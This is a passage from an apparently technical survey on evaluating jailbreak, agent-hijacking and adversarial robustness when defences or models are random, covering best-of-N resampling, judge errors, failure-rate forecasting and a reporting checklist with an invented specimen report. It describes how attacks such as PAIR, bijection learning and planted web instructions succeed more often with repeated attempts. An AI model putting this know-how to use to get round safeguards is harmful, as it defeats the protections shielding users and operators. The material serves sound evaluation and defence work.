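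The 83% from plain resampling may therefore be inflated by the judge's errors. If only the 31% of requests that succeeded on one try were real successes, a judge that wrongly flagged 2.8% of responses to the other requests would have produced the whole rise to 83%. There is no direct evidence that this happened. But text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 is often incoherent, and Huang and colleagues had found that their judge, also used here, sometimes flagged responses containing only a special marker. They dealt with that particular error by filtering out such responses.

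Some judges are themselves random. Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently on different runs. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. For Llama 3.1, this happened with only one request in 643. When a tester samples many responses and uses such a judge, each label depends on two random draws, one from the model and one from the judge.

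*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on responses from four open models under several kinds of attack, and reports that the judges did little better than chance. The researchers labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so judges may not do as badly on an ordinary mix of responses. But the flagged responses determine a best-of-K score.

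The same paper tries to correct for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one case, an attack based on drawing many samples had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The direction of this change is convincing, but its size is less certain. If 30% of flagged responses are harmful and a request has five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83% when the errors are independent, so multiplying by 30% would correct far too much.

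### Telling real failures from artefacts

The most reliable check is to have people read the flagged responses. The tester can save every response, so a reviewer can confirm a rare success without reproducing it. If a judge flags 1% of 5,000 responses, the reviewer has only about 50 to read and can move on to the next request after finding one real success. The reviewer needs a written definition of success that says whether the answer must be coherent, relevant and useful or merely not a refusal.

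A tester can also measure false alarms directly by collecting responses that people have confirmed as failures, dividing them into groups of K from the same request, and counting the groups in which the judge flags at least one. The share of groups flagged is the false success rate for the whole best-of-K procedure, and it includes the effect of errors clustering on certain requests. To keep this rate below 5% when K is 100, a judge with the same error rate on every request must wrongly flag no more than about one failed response in 2,000, which a check on a few hundred responses is too small to establish.

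*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This works well against scattered errors. With 100 responses and a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of five or more false flags is only 0.3%, compared with 63% for at least one. But requiring five flags also misses rare failures. If the model gives harmful help 1% of the time, and the judge catches every case with the same false-positive rate, the request will get five or more flags only about 5% of the time. An attacker with 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For rare failures, it is better to use the flags to choose which responses people should read.

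Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. When Larsen kept only responses on which two judges agreed, the share of requests whose labels changed fell only from 26.8% to 17.5%. He rightly warns that this filter can remove real variation and keep errors that both judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges that were almost unanimous about some types of request and consistently wrong. Running one judge several times on a saved response averages out its randomness but also leaves any systematic mistake.

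### Agents that meet the same instruction again

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as email, files or a web browser. An attacker can plant instructions in material that the agent will read while working for someone else. This is called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page may get many attempts with little effort, because every agent that reads the page makes its own random choices.

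In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repeated attempts to hijack an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks in simulated workplaces, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

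If every attack had the same 57% chance of success per attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. A fifth of them never did, which shows that the chances were very uneven. An attack with a 10% chance fails 25 times in a row only about 7% of the time, so most of the attacks that never worked probably had a chance well below 10%. They may still succeed for someone who can try hundreds of times.

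Repetition matters most for tasks that would cause severe harm but rarely succeed. A task with a 5% chance of success on one attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. CAISI notes that the five tasks differ widely in ways the average doesn't show, and that a rare theft of many files may matter more than a frequent but harmless email.

In the same tests, the success rate also depended on the attack used. On tasks in one simulated workplace that the attackers had not used to develop their methods, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. As with image classifiers, a tester who uses a weak attack or allows only one attempt can underestimate the risk.

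Judging whether an attack succeeded is often easier for agents than for chat models, because a program can check whether the agent sent the file or ran the script. CAISI still had to fix several bugs in the standard hijacking scenarios before using them.

Newer tests cover more models but do not isolate the effect of repetition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and even a success rate of one in 4,000 would almost certainly produce at least one success. The number of successes is more informative, and it differed sharply between models. The contestants kept changing their attacks, so the results combine the effects of new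 wording and new random draws.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and reports the share of scenarios in which an agent resists all of the first k attempts. This measure resembles worst-of-N accuracy, but the attacker can learn from each failure and change the next attempt. To find out how much of the attacker's success comes from chance alone, a tester would also have to repeat one unchanged instruction k times.

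## Estimating failure over many attempts from limited samples

With n recorded draws per input, a tester can estimate how often an attacker would succeed within any number of attempts up to n, without assuming anything about how q varies between inputs. For more than n attempts, the estimate depends on assumptions that the tester can only partly check against the recorded draws.

### Reusing the recorded draws

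Suppose a defence failed on c of n independent draws for one input. The tester imagines picking k of those draws at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no failure, so the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k draws were clean, every selection contains a failure and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n draws are independent and contain no failure with probability (1 − q)^k. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, trace the formula to 2021 work by Chen and colleagues on models that write computer code, where it estimates pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The same formula applies here, with broken defences counted as successes instead of correct programs.

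A more obvious method is to estimate q as c/n and substitute it into 1 − (1 − q)^k. With two failures in ten draws and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The unbiased formula gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

The simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. Because (1 − q)^k is a convex function of q, underestimating q raises the estimated chance of survival by more than overestimating q by the same amount lowers it. If q is 0.1, an attacker succeeds within ten attempts 65% of the time, but a tester who substitutes c/n from ten draws for q will report 49% on average.

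For a single input, the unbiased estimate can be very noisy. When k = n, it is 100% if the defence failed on any draw and 0% otherwise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance in this case as (1 − q)^n − (1 − q)^(2n). With q = 5% and ten draws, the standard error is 49 percentage points for k = 10 and 7 for k = 1. Averaging over a few hundred inputs reduces the error to a few points.

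### What zero failures can rule out

If a defence never fails in n draws of an input, the 95% upper bound on q is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the per-draw failure rate q is the value at which n clean draws in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This bound is 26% after ten clean draws and 1% after 299. A tester also needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1%, and about 30,000 when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

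The upper bound rises when the attacker can retry. After n clean draws, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of at least one success in k further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did, the bound is 95%, however large n is. To bring it below 5%, the tester needs about 58 clean draws for every attempt the attacker can make.

Pooling clean draws across many inputs gives a tighter bound, but only on the average q for those inputs. If 200 inputs each pass ten draws, the upper bound on their average q is 0.15%. If 1% of all possible inputs always defeated the defence, a random sample of 200 would still miss all of them 13% of the time.

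Even very large samples leave some doubt. In data that Singh and Singh reanalyse, a Llama 3 model failed 87 of 140 programming problems on all 10,000 attempts. If those problems are impossible for the model, 71.3% of the set should remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Slightly adjusting each problem's estimated success rate so that none is zero lowers the figure to 67.8%.

### Finding rare failures with fewer draws

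*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured rare failures directly by sending 313 harmful requests to five open models, with the wording unchanged, and collecting 10,000 responses to each. With one greedy response per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama appeared at least as safe as Qwen 2.5 7B with few responses per request, but less safe with more than 1,000.

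With 10,000 responses per request, even very rare false positives from the judge could account for some of the 74.0%. The much lower figure for Phi-4 suggests that such errors do not affect every model and request.

Angell and colleagues then tried to get the same information from fewer responses by importance sampling. They steer the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this steered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The average weighted count is an unbiased estimate of q for the original model.

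For example, suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.01% and the steered model gives it with probability 10%. In 500 responses, the steered model produces it about 50 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. A tester who took 500 responses from the original model would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

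The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so an outsider usually can't use it on a closed system. It also works poorly if the steered model tends to give different harmful answers from the original, because a few very large weights then dominate the average.

### Extrapolating with a Beta distribution

To estimate success beyond n attempts, researchers usually assume a shape for the distribution of q over inputs. The most common choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many inputs have q near 0.

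If q follows this distribution, the expected share of inputs on which the defence survives k attempts is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This equals a product of k simpler terms, (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the terms are 0.8, 0.9, 0.933 and so on up to 0.98 for the tenth attempt. The defence therefore holds on 80% of inputs for one attempt and on about 54% for ten. The first attempt defeats it on a fifth of the inputs, but the tenth defeats it on only 2% of those that remain, because the weakest inputs have mostly failed already.

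For large k, the surviving share is close to

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.2, ten times as many attempts multiply the surviving share by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. Distributions with the same mean can give very different curves:

| Distribution of q | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
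| α = 0.02, β = 0.08 | 80% | 75.8% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 80% | 53.8% | 34.2% | 21.6% |
| α = 2, β = 8 | 80% | 21.1% | 0.6% | 0.007% |

The power law comes from inputs with q near 0. After k attempts, most inputs with q well above 1/k have failed, so those that remain mostly have q below 1/k. If q follows a Beta distribution, the share of inputs with q below 1/k shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits this kind of Beta model to results on coding and mathematics problems, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the exponent.

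### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the Beta model to jailbreaks. They ran three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests and two judges, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the real success rates. Each attempt could use a new version of the attack as well as a new response, so q covers both sources of chance.

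They then pretended to have only 100 attempts per request and tried to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000. They chose the α and β that made the observed success counts most likely. Their preferred forecast uses only α from this fit, and starts from the share Sₙ that had succeeded within the n attempts available:

predicted share within N attempts = 1 − (1 − Sₙ)(n/N)^α

For the ADV-LLM attack on GPT-4.1-mini, about 63% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts, according to one judge. The forecast for 1,000 attempts was 74.3%, and the actual rate was 75.2%.

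The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 when they inserted c/n into the formula for each request. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 and a later passage 1.8 for what seems to be the same test, but 1.66 is the mean of the errors in its main table.) The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 with 200. They also forecast success within 50 attempts from only ten, with errors of 0.25 and 1.83 points in the two cases they report.

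The comparison method is easy to beat. For a request with one success in 100 attempts, it predicts a success rate over 1,000 attempts of 1 − 0.99^1000, which is practically 100%, and for a request with no successes it predicts 0%. It therefore in effect assumes that any request that fails in all of the first 100 attempts will keep failing, so its error of 12 points mostly reflects the share of requests that first succeeded later.

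An average error of 1.66 percentage points is impressive for a tenfold extrapolation. But nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk to a defender. The worst predicted a success rate of 82.5% when the real rate was 88.6%. When nearly every request succeeds, a small error in percentage points can also hide a large relative error in the share that remains unbroken. In one case the forecast for that share was 3.6%, almost three times the real figure of 1.3%. Statistical checks supported the Beta shape in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three to borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeed.

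Earlier forecasters often fitted a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this treats the points on the curve as independent measurements, although the tester computes them all from the same draws. The line can also predict success rates above 100%. Another problem is that the curve may change slope beyond the range of the data. For example, if the surviving share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, it falls from 100% after the first attempt to 17% after the tenth. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the real value is 5%.

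Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the counts instead and give extra draws to the inputs with the fewest successes so far. In tests on harmful requests, mathematics and programming, their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were generally closer to the real rates than those of earlier methods.

How to divide a fixed number of draws among inputs depends on what the tester wants to estimate. One draw per input estimates average accuracy most efficiently but gives no information about α. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 total draws, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten draws on each of 1,000 inputs.

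### Forecasting the worst of many different requests

An AI company may worry more about the most dangerous of 100,000 different requests than about one request repeated 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability q for each request in a small sample, then predict the largest q in a much bigger one. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives the score to expect from, for example, the most dangerous request in 90,000. The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave under fairly general conditions.

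The main tests used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the largest q among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The same dangerous information in different words would not have counted. In a smaller test that searched sampled responses for a keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts assume future requests come from the same source as the sample, and they depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest.

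### Why more inputs cannot replace more draws

Singh and Singh prove that n draws per input generally do not determine the success rate for more than n attempts, even with unlimited inputs. The counts give the averages of q, q², …, qⁿ over the inputs, but two distributions of q can match on all of these averages and differ on those of higher powers.

For example, suppose two defences are each tested with two draws per input. Under the first, half of the inputs fail with q = 0.4 and the rest never fail, as in defence C. Under the second, 80% of the inputs fail with q = 0.1 and 20% with q = 0.6. Both have an average q of 0.2 and an average q² of 0.08, so the expected test results are the same. But after ten attempts, the first defence survives on 50% of inputs and the second on 28%, and after 100 attempts the figures are 50% and almost zero.

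Singh and Singh calculated how much this matters in practice, using 10,000 recorded attempts on each of about 130 problems. They calculated the counts that an evaluation with 16 attempts per problem would produce if it had unlimited problems of the same kind. They then found every share of problems that could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given those counts. An unsolved problem corresponds to an input on which a defence still holds.

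| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The narrow ranges in the last column hold only if the counts are known exactly, which is not possible with a real test set. They still show that increasing the draws per input from 16 to 64 can remove most of the ambiguity.

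A Beta fit always gives one answer, even when the data are consistent with many. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fit predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, while all the others were above 20%. A smooth Beta curve fitted to the easy majority gives almost no probability to a success rate that low.

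### Resampling inputs as well as draws

A confidence interval for the wider population of inputs must allow for chance in both the choice of inputs and the draws. Bootstrapping can cover both by reusing the data to imitate repeating the study. The tester picks inputs at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeps each input's n draws together, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a forecast, the tester must refit α and β each time.

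Resampling whole inputs already accounts for chance in the draws, because each input's count c reflects it. If testers also resample the draws within each chosen input, they count this chance roughly twice when estimating average accuracy. This second resampling also causes bias when k is close to n, because an input with one failure in ten draws has a 35% chance of losing that failure, while an input with no failures cannot gain one.

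The published uncertainties for forecasts are sometimes too narrow for claims about a wider population of requests. Feng and colleagues report the spread over five random selections of attempts on the same 159 requests. They also derive an interval from the uncertainty in α, but treat the success rate within n attempts as known. In the ADV-LLM example, the choice of the 159 requests alone adds an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way to the forecast of 74.3%.

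Bootstrapping also fails when the tester has seen no failures, because every resample then has none either. Singh and Singh give an interval that works in this case and doesn't assume a Beta distribution. The tester first finds an exact 95% interval, from a to b, for the share of inputs that survive n draws. The share that survives k attempts, for k above n, then lies between a^(k/n) and b. If 120 of 200 inputs survive ten draws, the interval is about 53% to 67% for ten draws and 0.2% to 67% for 100 attempts. The second interval is valid but too wide to be much use for forecasting.

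### When the curve stops applying

All these methods assume that each attempt is a fresh, independent draw with the same q. If the test system stored its answers, 100 recorded answers would represent only one draw. A tester can also make the opposite mistake by using fresh draws to forecast attacks on a deployed system that reuses its randomness.

An attacker who learns from his failures changes q as he goes. If q stays at 1%, he succeeds within 100 attempts 63% of the time. If he learns enough from the first 50 attempts to raise q to 10% for the other 50, that rises to 99.7%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method for this reason.

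Some inputs may have a q of exactly zero, for example because a fixed filter blocks them every time. The ordinary Beta model does not allow this and predicts that every input will eventually fail. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a separate share π of inputs that never fail:

surviving share = π + (1 − π) · B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

It is difficult to estimate π, the share of inputs that are perfectly safe, from limited data. After 1,000 attempts, a defence with α = 0.02 and β = 0.08 looks much like one with 69% perfectly safe inputs, but after a million attempts only 60% of its inputs would have survived.

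A judge's false positives have the opposite effect, because they make inputs with q = 0 look as if they can fail. The forecast would then include the judge's mistakes as well as the defence's failures.

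## What a robustness report should state

Researchers have proposed at least seven ways to test or report robustness when the result depends on chance. Five come from the work on randomised defences and jailbreaks described earlier, and the other two concern attacks on language models. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) want testers to report results for every attack setting they tried. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) give less credit to attacks that need many calls to the model.

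| Proposal | Put forward by | Question | Extra cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-draw version tested alongside | Lucas and colleagues | How much protection remains if the attacker can predict the randomness? | A second attack | It is not the deployed system, and one seed may be unlucky |
| Worst-of-N accuracy | Wang and colleagues | How often does the defence survive N attempts? | N scoring draws per input | Unaltered inputs fail too, and N may hide many more draws |
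| Majority-vote accuracy | Kassis and colleagues | How accurate is a system that votes over K draws? | K draws for every answer, in use as well as in testing | It does not describe a system that answers from one draw |
| Defined quantities and judge checks | Chouldechova and colleagues | Do two success rates measure the same thing? | Human labels for each model and attack | A precise definition can still be a bad one |
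| Matched budgets and cumulative failure | Nguyen and colleagues | Does an attack beat repeating the plain request equally often? | As many responses to plain requests as to attacked ones | Equal numbers of responses can need very unequal computation |
| Success across configurations | Maple and colleagues | How much does the result depend on the attack's settings? | A run for every setting | It mixes new settings with new draws |
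| Discounted success rate | Menon and Cheng | How much does success depend on extra calls? | A record of calls | The discount depends on the declared budget |

A defender deciding whether to deploy a system needs worst-of-N accuracy, with N set to the number of attempts their attackers can make. A researcher claiming that a new jailbreak is better than an old one needs to compare them at the same attack budget. A weak attack makes the defence look too good on all of these measures.

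Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a precise but bad definition, a test that counts any response containing "hibiscus" as unsafe. Everyone would agree on the score, but it would not measure safety.

### Success across configurations

Most attacks on language models have settings, such as the number of rounds or the instructions given to a helper model, and papers often report only the best one. Maple and colleagues would publish the success rate for every setting, along with two summaries:

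variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds

They tested this on PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request and revises it after seeing the target's answers. They used 100 harmful requests and three sets of instructions for the rewriting model. With three rounds of rewriting against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three sets succeeded on 88%.

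Maple and colleagues conclude that the instructions are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. But three sets of instructions also give the attacker three chances. If successes under each set were independent, the union would be one minus the product of the three failure rates:

| Target and rounds | Each set of instructions | Union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
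| Mistral-7B, 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 93% | 96% |

In all six cases, the union is slightly below the figure expected under independence. It would be above that figure if each set of instructions specialised in different requests, so the results look more like three ordinary attempts at requests of varying difficulty.

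Maple and colleagues ran only one PAIR search at a time to exclude repeated sampling from the comparison, but combining three runs reintroduces it. Running the best instructions three times would be a better control. On Mistral-7B with one round, the best instructions succeed 24% of the time, so three independent runs would succeed at least once on between 24% and 56% of requests. That range includes the 48% success rate of the three combined runs.

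Maple and colleagues' second example has the same problem. It uses bijection learning, which teaches a model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 settings, with one response per request for each. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests and the average setting on 2.7%, while 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting. If each of the 36 responses had an independent 2.7% chance of success, about 63% of requests would succeed at least once, so repeated sampling alone could explain the 43%.

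Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the tester includes. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best rate was 81% and the mean was 15.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80. But only one of the six encoding levels worked well. If the tester had tried only that level, the mean would have been 65.7% and the sensitivity 0.19.

Under the paper's definition, that level leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the most successful version of the code attack seems to use no code. Sampling the plain requests equally often would have shown how much of the 81% was due to the attack.

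The full grid of results, which Maple and colleagues publish for Mistral-7B, is more useful than either summary. It requires no further tests once the tester has run every setting, and without it readers could not notice the unencoded row.

### A discount for extra calls

Menon and Cheng start from the fact that every call to a deployed model gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Their measure, ASR_STEP, gives each request a score of

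max(0, S − c(K/N)²)

and averages the scores. S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum K allowed. They set c to 0.2, so a success always scores between 0.8 and 1.

PAIR had a budget of 20 rounds, and GCG, a gradient-based attack, had 250 steps. Discounting cut PAIR's success rates on three models from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. Each fell by exactly a fifth because PAIR always used its whole budget. GCG's rates fell proportionally slightly less, for example from 54% to 45.3% on Vicuna, although its budget was more than ten times larger.

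The discount formula doesn't include the cost of a round, although Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's larger discount reflects a higher cost per round. It only compares the number of extra calls an attack uses with that attack's own limit. A success after 19 extra calls scores 0.8 if the limit was 19, and 0.999 if the limit was 249. A tester can therefore improve an attack's score by raising its limit, even if the attack never uses the additional calls.

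The discount is also small for a measure meant to reflect detection. An attack that always succeeds after 250 calls scores at least 80%, so it ranks above a single-call attack that succeeds 79% of the time. If each extra call carried a 1% risk of detection, the attacker would have an 83% chance of making 19 extra calls unnoticed, but only an 8% chance of making 249.

Multiplying each success by (1 − d)^K, where d is the chance of detection per call, would give a score with a clear meaning, but d differs between systems and the tester rarely knows it. A success-versus-budget curve lets each defender apply their own estimate of d. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate beside theirs. They ran each attack only once per request and plan to do repeated runs in future work.

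### Benchmarks that exclude randomness

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by excluding randomised defences. *RobustBench* (2020) presents a public leaderboard of image classifiers, and its organisers test them mainly with AutoAttack. Its rules, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, require "a fully deterministic forward pass (i.e. no randomness)". They also require generally non-zero gradients and exclude defences that run an optimisation loop while classifying.

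*RobustBench* restricts which defences it accepts, to keep out those that make standard attacks fail without being more robust. It argues that no standard test works well across all the excluded types, so each type would need its own time-consuming attack. Its abstract describes the restrictions as "possibly loosened in the future".

The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* similarly required every classifier's decision to be deterministic. They also let attackers make up to 1,000 queries per picture, enough to exploit even a small chance of failure.

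The ban on randomness is sensible for a leaderboard that relies on one automatic attack. Without it, the ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under a transfer attack would have ranked very high. But the ban leaves diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing without a common test, so their designers choose their own. A fixed-draw version of these defences would comply, although AutoAttack might still get poor gradients through a long purification process.

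Official tests of AI agents have started to report attack success rates at more than one attempt budget. CAISI, a US government centre, gave rates for one attempt and for 25 in its agent hijacking tests. Reporting both is much more useful to a defender than reporting either alone, though two points do not show how quickly the rate is still rising at 25 attempts.

### A checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist for adversarial defences are "neither necessary nor sufficient", and that following it blindly would probably do harm. The same is true of the list below, which is for reports that give a success rate or an accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red teaming only aims to show that a failure is possible, and that one confirmed example is enough for this.

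1. Describe the attacker and his attempt budget. The reader needs to know what counts as a win, how many times the attacker can submit an input, and why the tester chose that number. A defence with 80% average accuracy can have a worst-of-10 accuracy anywhere between 11% and 80%. For a randomised defence, the description should also say whether the attacker knows the next draw or only how the system makes its draws.

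2. Report how the tester built the attack, including the number of steps, draws per step and restarts, and how much accuracy changed when the tester doubled the steps and draws on some inputs. A large drop means that the original attack had not finished.

3. Give the number of scoring draws and say how the system made them. They should be independent of each other and of the draws used in the attack, because reused draws usually make the defence look too weak. Seeds need a clear description too. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 and say that their repeated test used the same settings. Taken literally, this would have produced 100 identical responses to each request. Their results show that the responses did vary, but a reader cannot tell how the program chose its random numbers.

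4. State when the attack stops and how the tester combines several attacks. Checking for success at every step gives the attacker many more draws than scoring only the final input. Combining attacks can have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input over all attacks. That works well for a deterministic defence, but five attacks that each leave q = 0.2 on every input would together give an accuracy of 33%, even if they all produced the same picture. The tester can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack for each input on one set of draws and scoring it on another.

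5. Run the same test on unaltered inputs, with the same number of draws. Otherwise the reader cannot separate the effect of the attack from the ordinary unreliability of the defence. For a language model, the control is the plain request with the same sampler settings and number of responses. The report should also say how it counts abstentions. The 2018 contest counted any valid picture that a model failed to classify as a win for the attacker, which would be harsh on a smoothing system that often abstains.

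6. Publish the number of failures and draws for each input. Anyone can then calculate average, worst-of-N or majority-vote accuracy, including for budgets that the tester did not consider. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because earlier researchers' logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

7. Plot success against the number of attempts. The curve shows whether failures come from a few hopeless inputs or from small chances spread over many. It should mark the point where recorded draws end and any forecast begins.

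8. Give intervals that treat the inputs as the sample, because pooling all the draws can make an interval far too narrow.

9. For language models, define success and check the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to a language model that followed written criteria. When they read the 50 responses selected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

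The tester should measure the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If t is the share of real successes that the judge flags and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the true one-shot success rate is (measured rate − f)/(t − f). With t = 90% and f = 1%, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of about 1.1%. This correction does not work for best-of-K rates.

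10. Test a fixed-draw version if the defence allows it. This shows how much the defence relies on the attacker not knowing the next draw. Lucas and colleagues recommend it for every defence that includes randomness.

### A specimen report

In this invented example, the defence is a filter for an image-sharing site that adds random noise to each picture, cleans it with a diffusion model, and then decides whether to block it. A report based on one scoring draw would give the filter's robust accuracy as 83.8%. A fuller report might read as follows.

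| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get one banned picture accepted |
| Attacker's knowledge | The whole system and how it makes its random draws, but not the next draw |
| Attempt budget | 100, from ten accounts with ten attempts each |
| Test set | 500 banned pictures |
| Attack | PGD with EOT, L∞ limit of 8/255, 200 steps, 20 draws per step, one start |
| Convergence check | Doubling both the steps and the draws on 50 pictures lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points |
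| Stopping rule | All 200 steps, with no early stop; only the final picture counts |
| Scoring | 100 new, independent draws per picture |
| Failures per attacked picture | None for 237 pictures, 1 to 20 for 163, 21 to 99 for 60, and 100 for 40 |
| Abstentions | None; the filter always accepts or blocks |
| Judge | None needed, because every test picture should be blocked |
| Fixed-draw version | 61.0% accuracy against an attacker who knows the seed (95% interval 56.7% to 65.3%) |

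The main results are the shares of pictures that the filter blocks every time:

| Submissions of the same picture | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures | 95% interval for attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 83.8% | 81.2% to 86.4% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 65.1% | 61.5% to 68.7% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 47.4% | 43.0% to 51.8% |

In the single-draw test, the filter stops about five attacked pictures in six, but an attacker allowed 100 attempts gets more than half of them through. The attacker doesn't always need to alter the picture, because about one unaltered picture in six also gets through at least once.

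Allowing resubmission also reverses the comparison with the fixed-draw version. With one attempt, new randomness seems to add about 23 points of accuracy. With 100 attempts, the randomised filter scores 47.4%, while the fixed-draw version still scores 61.0% because resubmitting doesn't help the attacker. If both attacks are equally strong, the site would do better to fix the seed, even if the attacker knows it.

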